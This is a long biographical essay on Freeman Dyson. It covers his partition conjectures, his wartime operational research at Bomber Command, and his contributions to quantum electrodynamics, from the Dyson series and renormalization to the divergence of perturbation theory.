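# The Life and Work of Freeman Dyson

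## Mathematics at Cambridge and statistics at Bomber Command, 1923–1947

Freeman Dyson (1923–2020) was a British-born mathematician and physicist who spent most of his career at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, New Jersey. Physicists know him best for unifying quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of how electrons and light interact. He also worked on random matrices, nuclear reactors and a bomb-driven spaceship, advised the US government on military questions, and from the 1970s wrote essays and books for general readers.

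Dyson went to school at Winchester, won a scholarship to Trinity College, Cambridge, at fifteen, and took it up in 1941. From July 1943 he worked as a civilian statistician at the headquarters of RAF Bomber Command. After the war he held a fellowship at Trinity, then left for Cornell University in the autumn of 1947. A year later he moved to the Institute for Advanced Study for several months. The two papers that made his name came out in 1949. He then spent two years at Birmingham, because his American fellowship required him to return to Britain. Although he never took a doctorate, he became a professor at Cornell in 1951 and at the Institute in late 1953. He kept the Institute post for more than six decades. The Institute, founded in 1930, is an independent centre for theoretical research with a small permanent faculty and a larger number of visiting members. It grants no degrees, and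 its professors have no teaching duties.

This chronology comes from *Freeman J. Dyson*, a memoir by Press and Finkbeiner (2021) for the US National Academy of Sciences. Both were Dyson's friends, and they admit that they often paraphrase his own words. This is a problem for the war years because, although Dyson wrote to his family at least weekly from 1941, his published accounts of Bomber Command date from 1979, 1998 and 2006 and do not always agree.

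### Cambridge and the theory of partitions

The teachers at Winchester left talented boys to study on their own. Dyson and his classmate James Lighthill, later an applied mathematician, worked through all 1,800 or so pages of Camille Jordan's *Cours d'Analyse*. The war had half emptied Cambridge by the time Dyson arrived. The younger mathematicians had left for war work, and the older ones lectured to tiny classes across a small table. Dyson heard G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood, the leading English analysts of their generation, and Abram Besicovitch, who became a friend and billiards opponent. They taught nineteenth-century mathematics, above all analysis (the rigorous study of limits, series and integrals), and had little interest in the abstract style then flourishing in France. Press and Finkbeiner think this old-fashioned training was exactly what Dyson later needed in physics, though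 his first interest was number theory in Hardy's style.

"Some Guesses in the Theory of Partitions", which Dyson wrote for the Cambridge student magazine *Eureka* in 1944, belongs to that tradition. A partition of a whole number is a way of writing it as a sum of positive whole numbers, ignoring order. The number 4 has five: 4, 3+1, 2+2, 2+1+1 and 1+1+1+1. Srinivasa Ramanujan, Hardy's collaborator, had proved that the number of partitions is divisible by 5 for 4, 9, 14 and so on, and by 7 for 5, 12, 19 and so on. He had also found a similar rule with 11 for 6, 17, 28 and so on. The proofs gave no way of sorting the partitions into five, seven or eleven equal groups.

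Dyson defined the rank of a partition as its largest part minus the number of its parts, and guessed that the partitions could be sorted by the remainder when the rank is divided by 5 or 7. A. O. L. Atkin and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer proved him right in 1954. The rank fails for 11 in the first case, the eleven partitions of 6, because 4+1+1 and 3+3 both have rank 1 and so fall into the same group. Dyson conjectured that some other quantity would work for 11 and named it the "crank" before anyone had found it. George Andrews and Frank Garvan found it in 1988, and it works for 5, 7 and 11. If a partition contains no 1s, its crank is its largest part. Otherwise, its crank is the number of parts larger than the number of 1s, minus the number of 1s.

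| Partition of 4 | Rank | Rank's remainder (÷5) | Crank | Crank's remainder (÷5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3+1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2+2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2+1+1 | −1 | 4 | −2 | 3 |
| 1+1+1+1 | −3 | 2 | −4 | 1 |

### Operational research and the risk of collision

Dyson had left Cambridge by the time the article appeared. He had been a fierce pacifist until he concluded from the example of Vichy France that people under invasion had to choose between collaboration and resistance. He took a hurried wartime degree after less than two years at Cambridge, and joined the Operational Research Section of Bomber Command on 25 July 1943, aged 19.

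Operational research is the use of statistics and scientific method to judge and improve military operations. Dyson (2006), in *A Failure of Intelligence*, credited the physicist Patrick Blackett with inventing the system for the navy, which needed impartial judges of whether an attack had sunk a U-boat. The official history, the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), dates its start earlier, to the scientists who introduced radar to Fighter Command. Basil Dickins, a civil servant, headed the operational research section at Bomber Command. Dyson did statistics under Reuben Smeed in the branch that studied bomber losses.

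Dyson arrived at Bomber Command the day after bombers attacking Hamburg had first dropped WINDOW, strips of aluminium-coated paper that filled German radar screens with false echoes. Only 12 of the 791 aircraft were lost, or 1.5%, compared with the usual rate of about 5%. Within a month the Germans had adapted and losses were back at 5%.

Smeed wanted crews to fly close together in a "stream", like ships in a convoy, because German radar and fighters could pick off a lone bomber far more easily. The crews kept edging out of the stream because they saw near-collisions every night and almost never saw a fighter. Smeed asked Dyson to find out how great the risk of collision was.

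In theory, a bomber's collision rate equals the density of bombers around it, times their average relative speed, times the area within which two aircraft would touch. For vertical collisions, that area is about four times the area of one bomber seen from above, because two identical shapes overlap whenever their centres lie within an outline twice as long and wide. Dyson estimated the vertical speed at 40 miles an hour, to within a factor of two, but he knew the density only to within a factor of ten, so the formula was useless for prediction. With every factor at its maximum, it did give an upper limit on collision losses of 1% of aircraft per operation.

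Dyson based his estimate of collision losses on bombers that had collided over Germany and come home. He found seven such collisions between heavy bombers, after excluding an eighth incident in which two pilots of light Mosquito bombers had been staging a mock dogfight over Munich. In training flights over England, where both lethal and non-lethal collisions left wreckage or witnesses, lethal ones outnumbered non-lethal ones by three to one. Applying that ratio to the seven collisions gave 21 lethal collisions over Germany, or 42 lost aircraft. That was 0.07% of 60,000 sorties, compared with total losses of about 5%. The three-to-one ratio was the least certain part of the estimate. The true ratio over Germany could be higher, because a damaged bomber might not get home, or lower, because a crew over England could more readily bail out and let the aircraft crash. Dyson ignored both effects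 and trusted the answer to within a factor of two.

The official record broadly supports him, though not his method. The Air Ministry reported an upper limit of 0.2% of sorties, later 0.25%, and its historians wrote that figures from Britain were no help because conditions there were different. Late in the war the section had better data, which showed that 64% of the aircraft that collided over enemy territory went missing. If both aircraft returned from each of Dyson's seven collisions, those fourteen aircraft would be the other 36%, and about 25 would have been lost, giving a loss rate of 0.04%, which is within his margin.

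Dyson's memory of the background is less reliable. He recalled that Smeed had no evidence when he handed over the problem, but in May 1942 the section had already estimated that the thousand-bomber raid on Cologne would cause at most one collision an hour. The commander-in-chief, Sir Arthur Harris, acted on the section's collision reports and ordered crews to close up the stream.

### Testing the MONICA radar

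MONICA was a radar in the bomber's tail that squealed over the intercom when another aircraft approached from behind. Crews often switched it off because of the constant false alarms. Smeed asked Dyson whether it saved lives.

Simply comparing bombers with and without MONICA would have been misleading, because Bomber Command fitted the device mostly to Halifaxes, which had higher loss rates than Lancasters, and tended to send Halifaxes on less dangerous operations. Dyson found a way around this problem.

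1. He split the records by operation and type of aircraft, so that "Halifaxes on Bremen on March 5" formed one group and "Lancasters on Berlin on December 2" another.
2. In each group he worked out how many MONICA aircraft would have been lost if the device made no difference. He subtracted this from the number actually lost.
3. He worked out the variance of that difference, a measure of how far chance alone would move it.
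4. He added up the differences over all groups, added up the variances, and compared the first total with the square root of the second.

Suppose 100 Halifaxes fly, 60 of them with MONICA, and five do not return. Without any effect, three of the five should be MONICA aircraft. If the actual number is four, the group contributes +1. In modern notation, with *N* aircraft, *m* of them carrying the device and *L* lost, the expected loss is *mL/N* and the variance is

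$$V=\frac{L\,m\,(N-m)(N-L)}{N^2(N-1)}$$

which comes to about 1.15 in the example. One group tells almost nothing. Dozens together can, and no group is distorted by the mix of aircraft in another.

A large negative total would have meant that MONICA worked. The total was slightly positive, less than one standard deviation above zero, so the difference was well within the range expected by chance. The crews had been right to switch it off. Dyson later described the method as meta-analysis, done before epidemiologists had a name for it. It is closer to the test for stratified tables that Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published in 1959, which meta-analysts also use.

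German night fighters eventually carried a receiver called Flensburg, listed in the glossary of *Journal 28 Seminar Electronic Warfare*, which let them home on MONICA's signal. The bombers saved by MONICA's warnings and those lost because its signal gave them away could have cancelled out in the totals, leaving no net effect.

### Experience, hidden guns and the turrets

Dyson next used the method to test the belief, very important to morale, that crews became safer once they had survived their first few operations. A normal tour was thirty operations. If the loss rate per operation is *p*, a crew finishes its tour with probability (1 − *p*)³⁰, which is about 0.29 at a 4% loss rate and 0.21 at 5%. The elite Pathfinder crews, who marked targets for the rest, signed on for sixty operations and had about one chance in eleven of finishing. The 4% and 5% loss rates are for the worst part of the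 war. 429sqn.ca's *Bomber Command Summary of Sorties and Losses 1939-45* lists 7,449 aircraft missing out of 297,663 sent out at night over the whole war, or 2.5%. At that rate, 47% of crews would finish a tour.

The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same from first operation to last, and Dyson found that it did, with novices and veterans dying at the same rate. The Command never accepted this. An earlier study by the same section had found that experience improved survival, as Dyson acknowledged in his 1979 memoir *Disturbing the Universe*, excerpted on a squadron history site. In *Opinions from inside the Operational Research Section of Bomber Command*, he held that the advantage existed in 1942 but had gone by 1944. The Air Ministry records the earlier study but no reversal. In 1942 the section looked at Halifax pilots who had gone missing. Those with fewer than three preliminary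 trips had lasted about two operations on main targets, and those with six had lasted about eight. The design was weak because it left out every pilot who survived. Dyson's comparison within each operation was better, but all that seems to survive of its results is his recollection that they were clear.

Skill stopped helping because of a weapon the Germans called *Schräge Musik*, guns that fired upwards at a steep angle from a night fighter flying underneath the bomber, where nobody in the crew could see it. Dyson's accounts contradict each other most sharply on what the section knew about it. In 1979 he wrote that the section had a theory to explain the finding, called "Upward-Firing Guns". In *Failure to provide defence for pilots*, an interview recorded in June 1998, he said that "we discovered only after the war" that such guns existed. In 2006 he called missing them the section's greatest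 failure, and said it had learned of them too late to act.

The later versions are more believable because they blame Dyson and his colleagues, and because the Air Ministry's long account of the section's work on losses contains no theory about upward-firing guns. Perhaps somebody in the office guessed at such guns and nobody followed it up, but Dyson did not tell it that way in any of the three versions.

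Smeed and Dyson concluded that if gunners rarely saw the fighters that killed them, the Command should remove two gun turrets from every heavy bomber and cut the crew from seven to five. By Dyson's account, the bombers would fly 50 miles an hour faster and spend less time over Germany. Dyson wrote that Dickins never had the courage to press Harris to make the change.

The gain of 50 miles an hour looks too high. Air resistance rises with the square of speed, so the engine power needed rises with the cube. For a bomber cruising at around 210 miles an hour to reach 260 on the same power, its drag at any given speed would have to fall by nearly half. Removing two turrets probably wouldn't have reduced it that much, even allowing for the weight saved. But the proposal would have reduced deaths even without a gain in speed, because each lost bomber would have carried five men instead of seven.

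It is harder to say whether the guns were useless. Most of the airmen who had been shot down and escaped back to Britain told Smeed that they never saw a fighter. They were a biased sample, because crews whose gunners warned them in time flew home and were not interviewed this way. Some squadrons believed that night fighters shied away from a bomber that fired first. The Air Ministry recorded that the section checked this by comparing two bomber groups, and concluded that the group readier to fire was in more danger of attack and that bombers were also hitting each other. The section did recommend carrying less ammunition. It found that 2,000 rounds were enough for the rear turret in 99% of combats, and proposed carrying 3,000, although there was room for 10,000.

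### The Lancaster's escape hatch

Dyson shared an office with Mike O'Loughlin, a man his own age whom the army had discharged for epilepsy. O'Loughlin was angry about the bombers' escape hatches. According to figures Dyson gave in 1979, about 50% of men escaped from American bombers shot down in daylight, 25% from Halifaxes and Stirlings at night, and only 15% from Lancasters. Darkness might explain why more men escaped from American aircraft, but the Halifax and the Lancaster both flew at night. O'Loughlin thought the Lancaster's hatch, 22 inches wide compared with the Halifax's 24, was too narrow for a man in a flying suit and parachute harness to get through in a falling aircraft. He spent two years fighting to have it enlarged, and "ultimately he succeeded".

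Dyson ended the story differently in the 1998 interview, saying in *Problems in bombing policy and aircraft design* that O'Loughlin never succeeded before the end of the war. The two statements are compatible only if the change came too late to save anyone. Dyson also simplified his argument. He now gave the British escape rate as about 12% and blamed the entire difference from the American 50% on the size of the hatches, dropping his earlier point about daylight.

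Dyson was right that men escaped from Lancasters much less often than from Halifaxes, and the official figures show a wider gap than his. According to the Air Ministry, the section found that 11% of missing Lancaster crew survived as prisoners, compared with 17% from Stirlings and 29% from Halifaxes. Dyson had grouped Stirlings and Halifaxes together. Besides the hatch, the section suspected the Lancaster's narrow fuselage, cramped forward compartment and greater tendency to break up in the air. It suggested adding a rear floor hatch, redesigning hatches to stop them jamming, and giving crews more escape drill. Since the complaint did reach official documents, O'Loughlin seems to have been less alone in his struggle than Dyson remembered, though he was no more successful.

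### Harris and Dickins

Dyson blamed much of this on Harris and Dickins. He considered Harris "a typical example of a prescientific military man". In 1979 he told a story about Dickins looking at a plot of a raid on Frankfurt, with a three-mile circle drawn round the aiming point. In the story, Dickins saw very few bombs inside the circle and told a sergeant to change it to a five-mile circle before the plot went to Harris. By 1998, in *The people at Operations Research in Bomber Command*, Dyson was calling Dickins "a very spineless character" who never told Harris anything unwelcome. The three-mile circle is at least plausible, since three miles was the Command's original standard for a bomb on target.

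Randall Wakelam, a historian and former Canadian air force officer, formed a different view of Harris from the archives. In *Bomber Harris and Precision Bombing*, Wakelam (2011) quotes minutes in which senior officers welcome the section's criticism. In July 1942 the section reported on the failure of a dozen attacks on Essen. Staff officers agreed that their methods had not worked, and Harris ordered his groups to study the report and brief crews from it. In February 1944 Dickins proposed an overhaul of tactics, with smaller forces and more diversions to confuse the German fighters. Harris answered "I agree", and the orders went out on 22 March. Eight days later the Command sent 795 bombers to Nuremberg on a long straight route with no diversions and lost about 12% of them.

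Wakelam's evidence has its own weakness. Gordon, reviewing Wakelam's book *The Science of Bombing*, praises the archival work but complains that the book relies too heavily on a report Dickins himself signed, which accounts for 21 of the first 30 footnotes in one chapter. Wakelam's article also quotes Dickins for the claim that frank advice was always welcome. The Air Ministry's historians, too, worked mainly from accounts that the research sections had written about themselves.

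The minutes, however, date from the time, and they show Harris reading and acting on bad news, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Dickins never delivered any. But nearly all of it was bad news about *how* to bomb. Dyson's deeper complaint was that nobody told Harris the basic strategy was wrong, and the record supports him on that point. The Air Ministry stated that the section did not try to study which target systems to attack, and left the effect of bombing on the German economy to another ministry. Dyson attributed the silence about strategy to cowardice, but it was partly due to this division of labour. He was also nineteen or twenty, fairly junior in the section, and mostly confined to headquarters, so he would have seen few of the minutes that Wakelam read.

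### Siegel's conjecture

At the end of the war, Dyson was undecided between mathematics and physics. The number theorist Harold Davenport had suggested that he try to prove a conjecture of Carl Ludwig Siegel, and Dyson decided that he would become a mathematician if he succeeded and a physicist if he failed.

The conjecture concerns how well fractions can approximate irrational numbers. For any irrational number α, infinitely many fractions *p/q* lie within 1/*q*² of it. Siegel conjectured that if α is algebraic, meaning that it solves a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, then replacing the exponent 2 with any larger number leaves only finitely many such fractions. According to Press and Finkbeiner, Dyson gave up after three months.

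In a 1947 paper, Dyson proved the statement for every exponent above √(2*n*), where *n* is the degree of the equation. For the cube root of 2, *n* is 3 and the bound is about 2.45. Axel Thue had reached 2.5 in 1909, and Klaus Roth reached the target of 2 in 1955. Dyson later doubted that he could have been a mathematician of the first rank. He was happiest when someone else gave him a hard, well-defined problem, and several such problems were blocking progress throughout physics.

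Dyson learned quantum field theory at Trinity from Nicholas Kemmer, who owned apparently the only copy in England of Gregor Wentzel's wartime textbook on the subject. Kemmer and Rudolf Peierls, who was in Birmingham, both told him to study with Hans Bethe at Cornell. The physicist G. I. Taylor added that the brightest people from Los Alamos had gone there. Funded by a Commonwealth Fellowship, Dyson sailed to New York on the *Queen Elizabeth* and reached Ithaca in the autumn of 1947.

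## Quantum electrodynamics and the road to a professorship, 1947–1953

A few months before Dyson reached Cornell, Willis Lamb and Robert Retherford at Columbia University used microwave techniques from wartime radar to compare two energy levels of hydrogen, 2S₁/₂ and 2P₁/₂. In Paul Dirac's relativistic theory of the electron, the two levels have exactly the same energy. Lamb and Retherford found a gap of about 1,000 megacycles per second, known as the Lamb shift. The Lamb shift dominated the Shelter Island conference of 2–4 June 1947. According to Dyson's *Hans Bethe and Quantum Electrodynamics* (2005), the conference set the direction of physics for the next thirty years.

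In quantum electrodynamics (QED), the obvious cause was the electron's interaction with its own electromagnetic field. Physicists calculated with the theory using a perturbation series, a sum of successive corrections, each multiplied by a higher power of the fine-structure constant α, about 1/137. The first approximation described the emission and absorption of light very well. The next should have shifted the energy levels of hydrogen slightly, but when Robert Oppenheimer calculated the shift in 1930, it came out infinite. The historian Blum (2026) recounts in *Probing the Consistency of Quantum Field Theory I* that most physicists concluded that the theory was inconsistent and waited for a better one. Lamb and Retherford had now measured the shift and found that it was small.

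Bethe had an answer within weeks. He reasoned that a free electron's infinite interaction with its own field is already part of its measured mass, so he subtracted it from the infinite interaction of an electron in hydrogen. He cut off what remained at a plausible energy and got 1,040 megacycles. But he had ignored relativity, and Press and Finkbeiner describe his choice of which infinities to cancel as ad hoc. Bethe had already given the full problem to another student, so he gave Dyson an easier version with an imaginary electron without spin.

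### Three ways to calculate

By the spring of 1948 three theorists could get finite answers from quantum electrodynamics. Sin-Itiro Tomonaga, working in wartime Japan, had rewritten the older field theory, in which electrons and light are both fields spread through space, so that it obeyed relativity at every step. Julian Schwinger at Harvard used long algebraic calculations and Green's functions, which describe how a disturbance at one point affects the field at another. He found that the electron's magnetism should be 1 + α/2π, or about 1.00116, times Dirac's value, which agreed with a new measurement. Oppenheimer joked that Schwinger's lectures showed that only Schwinger could do the calculations.

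Richard Feynman, who was at Cornell, hardly used fields. He drew the lines along which particles travel and the points where they meet, gave each line and point a mathematical factor, multiplied the factors and added up the results for all possible positions. He based this on his idea that a particle's quantum amplitude (the number whose square gives a probability) is a sum over all its possible histories. He had guessed many of the rules, and his talk at the Pocono conference that spring was poorly received. Dyson had offered to teach him proper field theory, but Feynman had turned him down.

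All three methods agreed with experiment, but the experiments tested only the first correction, so the methods could still have differed at the next one.

That summer Dyson drove from Cleveland to Albuquerque with Feynman, arguing about physics for days. He also heard Schwinger lecture at the University of Michigan, and in the afternoons Schwinger patiently explained his methods to him. Dyson realised that Schwinger's theory was the same as Tomonaga's. On a night bus going east at the end of the summer, he saw how Feynman's theory fitted in with theirs. He placed the bus in Kansas in some retellings and in Nebraska in others. He told Web of Stories, an archive of filmed recollections, that he wrote a first account at the International House in Chicago and the official version in Princeton. The *Physical Review* received the paper on 6 October 1948.

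### The Dyson series

The paper, "The Radiation Theories of Tomonaga, Schwinger, and Feynman", derives Feynman's rules from the field theory of the other two. Its starting point is the equation for how a quantum state Ψ changes under an interaction energy *H*. In units where the speed of light and Planck's constant divided by 2π are both 1, adding up the changes from the starting time *t*₀ gives

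$$\Psi(t)=\Psi(t_0)-i\int_{t_0}^{t}H(t_1)\,\Psi(t_1)\,dt_1$$

The unknown state also appears on the right. Replacing it there with the whole right-hand side, over and over, produces terms with one *H*, two *H*s, three *H*s and so on, always with the later *H* to the left of the earlier one. If every time is then allowed to run over the full range, each set of *n* moments turns up *n*! times, once in every order, so the term must be divided by *n*!. The result is the Dyson series:

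$$S=\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\frac{(-i)^n}{n!}\int d^4x_1\cdots\int d^4x_n\;T\big[H(x_1)\cdots H(x_n)\big]$$

*S* turns the particles that enter a collision into those that leave it. Each *x* is a point in space and time, *H*(*x*) is the interaction energy per unit volume at that point, and *T* puts the factors in time order. The *n* = 0 term represents no interaction, and the *n*th term covers everything that can happen through *n* interactions.

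In QED, *H*(*x*) is the charge *e* times two electron factors and one photon factor. One electron factor can remove an electron arriving at *x*, and the other can create one leaving it. The photon factor creates or absorbs a photon.

When two electrons repel each other through the *n* = 2 term, the electron factors at *x*₁ take in the first electron and send it out with a new momentum, and those at *x*₂ do the same for the second. This leaves one photon factor at each point. Since no photon enters or leaves the collision, a photon created at one point must be absorbed at the other. Time ordering ensures that the earlier point emits it. The pair of photon factors therefore reduces to a single function of the separation between *x*₁ and *x*₂, which is the factor Feynman gave to a photon line.

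The term is drawn as two electron lines joined by a wavy line. Each meeting point contributes a factor of *e*, so the diagram is proportional to *e*², and for slow electrons it gives the ordinary electrical repulsion. Swapping the labels *x*₁ and *x*₂ gives the same diagram, which cancels the factor of 1/2!. A second diagram, with the outgoing electrons exchanged, has a minus sign because electrons are identical. Older methods needed separate terms for a photon emitted by the first electron and one emitted by the second, and the number of terms grew rapidly at higher orders.

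*Feynman's proper time approach to QED* objects that Dyson's paper does not make the two theories strictly equivalent, and that it made people forget how Feynman had first reached his rules. This is fair, since Dyson matched the theories term by term in the series and so could not show anything about physics that the series misses. But physicists had only the series to calculate with. According to *Richard Feynman's talent for finding things out* (2023), the number of *Physical Review* articles using the diagrams doubled about every two years between 1949 and 1954.

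Oppenheimer, who directed the Institute for Advanced Study, was harder to convince. When Dyson arrived there that autumn, Oppenheimer handed him a recent talk arguing that QED was not a complete theory and that progress would come from nuclear experiments. Dyson replied with a memorandum on 18 October 1948. His lectures went badly at first. *Memories of Julian Schwinger* (2014) repeats an account in which Oppenheimer's questions silenced him until Bethe intervened. By January 1949 Dyson and Oppenheimer could disagree amicably. Dyson told his parents that he and Oppenheimer both expected the existing methods to be scrapped eventually, though he thought they would explain the nucleus first.

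### Renormalization to all orders

The first paper left open whether infinities would return in the higher-order corrections. Dyson answered this in the second, *The S Matrix in Quantum Electrodynamics*, published four months later.

Infinities come from closed loops in a diagram, because the momentum going round a loop can take any value and the calculation has to add up all of them. Each loop contributes four powers of momentum, one for each dimension of space and time. Each internal electron line takes away one power and each internal photon line takes away two. At every meeting point two electron lines and one photon line come together, and this fixes the number of internal lines and loops. The total comes to

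$$D=4-\tfrac{3}{2}E_e-E_\gamma$$

where *E*ₑ is the number of external electron lines, which enter or leave the diagram, and *E*ᵧ is the number of external photon lines. If *D* is negative, the sum over large momenta converges, unless a smaller part of the diagram diverges by itself. If *D* is zero or more, it can diverge.

In the electron self-energy, an electron emits and reabsorbs a photon, and *D* = 4 − 3 − 0 = 1. In the photon self-energy, a photon briefly becomes an electron and a positron, and *D* = 4 − 0 − 2 = 2. The vertex correction changes the point where an electron absorbs a photon, and it has *D* = 4 − 3 − 1 = 0.

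| Diagram | External electron lines | External photon lines | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron self-energy | 2 | 0 | 1 | Diverges and changes the mass |
| Photon self-energy | 0 | 2 | 2 | Diverges and changes the charge |
| Vertex correction | 2 | 1 | 0 | Diverges, but cancels against part of the electron self-energy |
| Light scattering off light | 0 | 4 | 0 | Finite, because the divergent parts cancel |
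| Two electrons scattering | 4 | 0 | −2 | Converges |

The formula does not include the number of meeting points, so a diagram with a thousand of them has the same *D* as the simplest one with the same external lines. No new types of infinity therefore appear at higher orders. In Enrico Fermi's theory of beta decay, by contrast, every extra meeting point makes the divergence worse, and physicists soon found that renormalization did not work for that theory.

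The remaining infinities are absorbed into the electron's measured mass and charge. The equations contain a "bare" mass *m*₀ and a "bare" charge *e*₀, which nobody can observe because an electron always carries its own field. The electron self-energy adds δ*m* to the bare mass, so the measured mass is *m* = *m*₀ + δ*m*. The photon self-energy multiplies the bare charge by a constant factor, so the measured charge is *e* = √*Z*₃ *e*₀. When every prediction is written in terms of the measured *m* and *e*, the infinite parts cancel.

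They are also milder than *D* suggests. If the sum stops at some high energy Λ, the first correction to the mass is roughly

$$\delta m\approx\frac{3\alpha}{2\pi}\,m\,\ln\frac{\Lambda}{m}$$

Even with Λ at 10²² times the electron's rest energy, this is less than a fifth of the mass.

A complicated diagram can contain many self-energies and vertex corrections, one inside another. Dyson removed them, leaving a "skeleton", and used equations that give the self-energy at each order from lower-order results. If the lower orders are finite after renormalization, the next one is too.

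Dyson's proof had gaps, but later work on them did not overturn his result. Two divergent parts of a diagram can share a line, in which case neither can be dealt with before the other. Abdus Salam, then a student at Cambridge, showed how to handle these overlapping divergences, and John Ward at Oxford avoided them by using an identity that links the vertex correction to the electron self-energy. Dyson had also assumed that counting powers was enough to decide whether a diagram converges, and Steven Weinberg proved this in 1960. nLab's *Schwinger-Tomonaga-Feynman-Dyson* credits Henri Epstein and Vladimir Glaser with a fully rigorous version in 1973.

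### Why the full series diverges

Dyson had shown that each term is finite, but not that the series converges. He spent much of his time at Birmingham trying to prove that it does, and in April 1951 he wrote to Bethe that he was sure it could be done. Wolfgang Pauli in Zurich doubted that such a proof would be worth much, and joked that Dyson was the "Weierstrass" of theoretical physics, after the nineteenth-century mathematician devoted to power series. Dyson later recalled that he realized on a walk with Pauli that summer that the series must diverge, and that Pauli answered, "I told you so." Salam, who visited Dyson in Zurich, reported the change of mind to Nicholas Kemmer, so the evidence for it does not depend on Dyson's memory.

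The argument takes up less than two pages of Dyson (1952), in *Divergence of Perturbation Theory in Quantum Electrodynamics*. It runs as follows.

1. Suppose that some measurable quantity is a series in powers of *e*², and that the series converges for some positive *e*². Then it must also converge for small negative values of *e*².
2. A negative *e*² describes an imaginary world in which like charges attract and opposite charges repel.
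3. In that world, creating *N* particles costs energy in proportion to *N*, but gathering the electrons in one place and the positrons in another releases energy in proportion to *N*². For large enough *N* the gain exceeds the cost.
4. Empty space is therefore unstable. By quantum tunnelling it can always turn into a state full of particles, which then goes on creating more.
5. No well-behaved quantity can exist in such a world, so the series cannot converge there, and therefore it cannot converge in ours.

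The crossover in step 3 comes at *N* of about 1/*e*², so Dyson estimated that the terms shrink until roughly the 137th and then grow without limit. Angas Hurst, a student at Cambridge, reached the same conclusion by counting diagrams. The number of diagrams at order *n* grows roughly as *n*!, which eventually grows faster than the powers of the coupling constant shrink.

The divergence makes no practical difference. Hurst proposed that the series is asymptotic, so the error from stopping early is about the size of the first term left out. In a toy series with terms *n*!/137ⁿ, the smallest term is about 10⁻⁵⁸, far below anything an experiment could detect. *From Euler's play with infinite series to the anomalous magnetic moment* (2018) cites the close agreement between QED and experiment as reason to believe that its series is asymptotic.

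Dyson described the argument as "lacking in mathematical rigor and in physical precision". Step 5 is the weak point, because an unstable vacuum makes divergence likely without proving it. The same reasoning gives the right answer in a simpler case. As *Struggles with the Continuum* explains, a particle on a spring with an added force can escape to infinity if that force changes sign, and Barry Simon proved around 1969 that the corresponding series diverges. Hurst proved divergence for a simplified field theory, but his proof depends on all the diagrams having the same sign, whereas those in QED have different signs and largely cancel.

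Gerard 't Hooft found a different argument for divergence in 1979. In *Asymptotic behaviour of the QED perturbation series*, Huet, Rausch de Traubenberg and Schubert (2017) consider the two arguments enough to rule out convergence of the full series, though they acknowledge that little is known about its very high terms. They also cite Predrag Cvitanović's 1977 conjecture that the series for the electron's magnetic moment converges if diagrams with closed electron loops are left out. Dyson's argument does not apply to this reduced series, because no pairs are created without those loops. The full series very probably diverges, but this has not been proved.

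Dyson called the result "a terrible blow to all my hopes". He had wanted to show that QED was complete and could serve as a model for a theory of nuclear forces. In the paper he leaned towards the possibility that QED was only a "half-theory" that needed new physics, which was close to what Oppenheimer had told him in 1948.

### The electron's magnetic moment

The most precise test of the series is still the quantity Schwinger calculated, the anomaly *a*, which is the fraction by which the electron's magnetic moment exceeds Dirac's value. Schwinger's result, α/2π, gives 0.0011614. The calculation now extends to the fifth power of α, with 891 diagrams at the fourth power and 12,672 at the fifth. *Measured Lepton Magnetic Moments* (Gabrielse and Venanzoni, 2025) gives the precision of the measured moment as one part in 10¹³.

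*Lepton Magnetic Moments* (2026) gives the latest measured value as 0.00115965218059(13) and the latest predicted value as 0.00115965218023(9), with the uncertainty in the last digits in brackets. The two differ by (36 ± 16) × 10⁻¹⁴, or 2.3 standard deviations, which is too little to count as a conflict.

But the prediction needs a value for α, and the two best measurements, made with caesium atoms in 2018 and rubidium atoms in 2020, disagree by more than five standard deviations. The figure above uses the rubidium value. The caesium value is about 1.2 parts in a billion larger, which raises the prediction by about 135 × 10⁻¹⁴ and changes the difference to roughly −99 × 10⁻¹⁴, nearly four standard deviations in the opposite direction. Taking a compromise between the two, *100 years of spin* (2026) puts the agreement between theory and experiment at 0.7 parts per trillion of the whole magnetic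 moment. The disagreement over α was still unresolved in August 2026, when *Technical Proposal for the Atom Interferometer CERN Experiment (AICE) Facility* (2026) listed resolving it among the aims of a new experiment.

### Fermi's objection and Oppenheimer's offer

At Cornell from 1951, Dyson set a large group of graduate students to work on the strong force between protons, neutrons and mesons (mesons were then thought to carry it). The force is too strong for a perturbation series, so they used an approximation that ignores states with more than a few particles. Their results came fairly close to Fermi's measurements of meson scattering, and in the spring of 1953 Dyson took them to Chicago to show Fermi.

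Fermi asked how many adjustable parameters the calculation contained, and Dyson said four. Fermi then quoted John von Neumann as saying that "with four parameters I can fit an elephant", and that a fifth would let him make it wiggle its trunk. Press and Finkbeiner are not sure whose joke this was, since Dyson is the only source and did not tell it for four decades. Fermi was right to be unimpressed, because protons, neutrons and mesons are made of quarks, which nobody had yet proposed. The theory behind the calculation was therefore wrong, however well the numbers fitted. Dyson disbanded the group and gave up the subject.

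Press and Finkbeiner write that Dyson accepted the Institute professorship in late 1953 as a result of his meeting with Fermi. Other accounts say that Oppenheimer offered him the post in December 1952, "for proving me wrong". The Institute's obituary, reproduced by MacTutor as *Scientist and Writer, Who Dreamt Among the Stars, Dies at 96*, dates the permanent appointment to 1953, after temporary memberships in 1948 and 1950. The American Philosophical Society's *Freeman Dyson Proves Robert Oppenheimer Wrong*, which reproduces the appointment letter from Dyson's papers, also dates the appointment to 1953. The simplest reading is that the offer came in late 1952 and the appointment followed the next year. If so, Dyson already had the offer when he went to see Fermi, and the meeting affected his choice of research more than his move to the Institute.

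### The Nobel Prize

Tomonaga, Schwinger and Feynman shared the 1965 Nobel Prize in Physics for QED. Press noted in an obituary that the prize can be split at most three ways. Johnston (2020), in *Freeman Dyson*, reports that some physicists thought Dyson deserved a Nobel and that he always played this down. Weinberg said that the Nobel committee had "fleeced" Dyson. Dyson replied in 2009 that to win the prize one should find a deep problem and stay with it for ten years, and "that wasn't my style". Neither man could have known how the committee had weighed Dyson's case, because the Nobel Foundation keeps its records secret for fifty years and those for 1965 were still closed.

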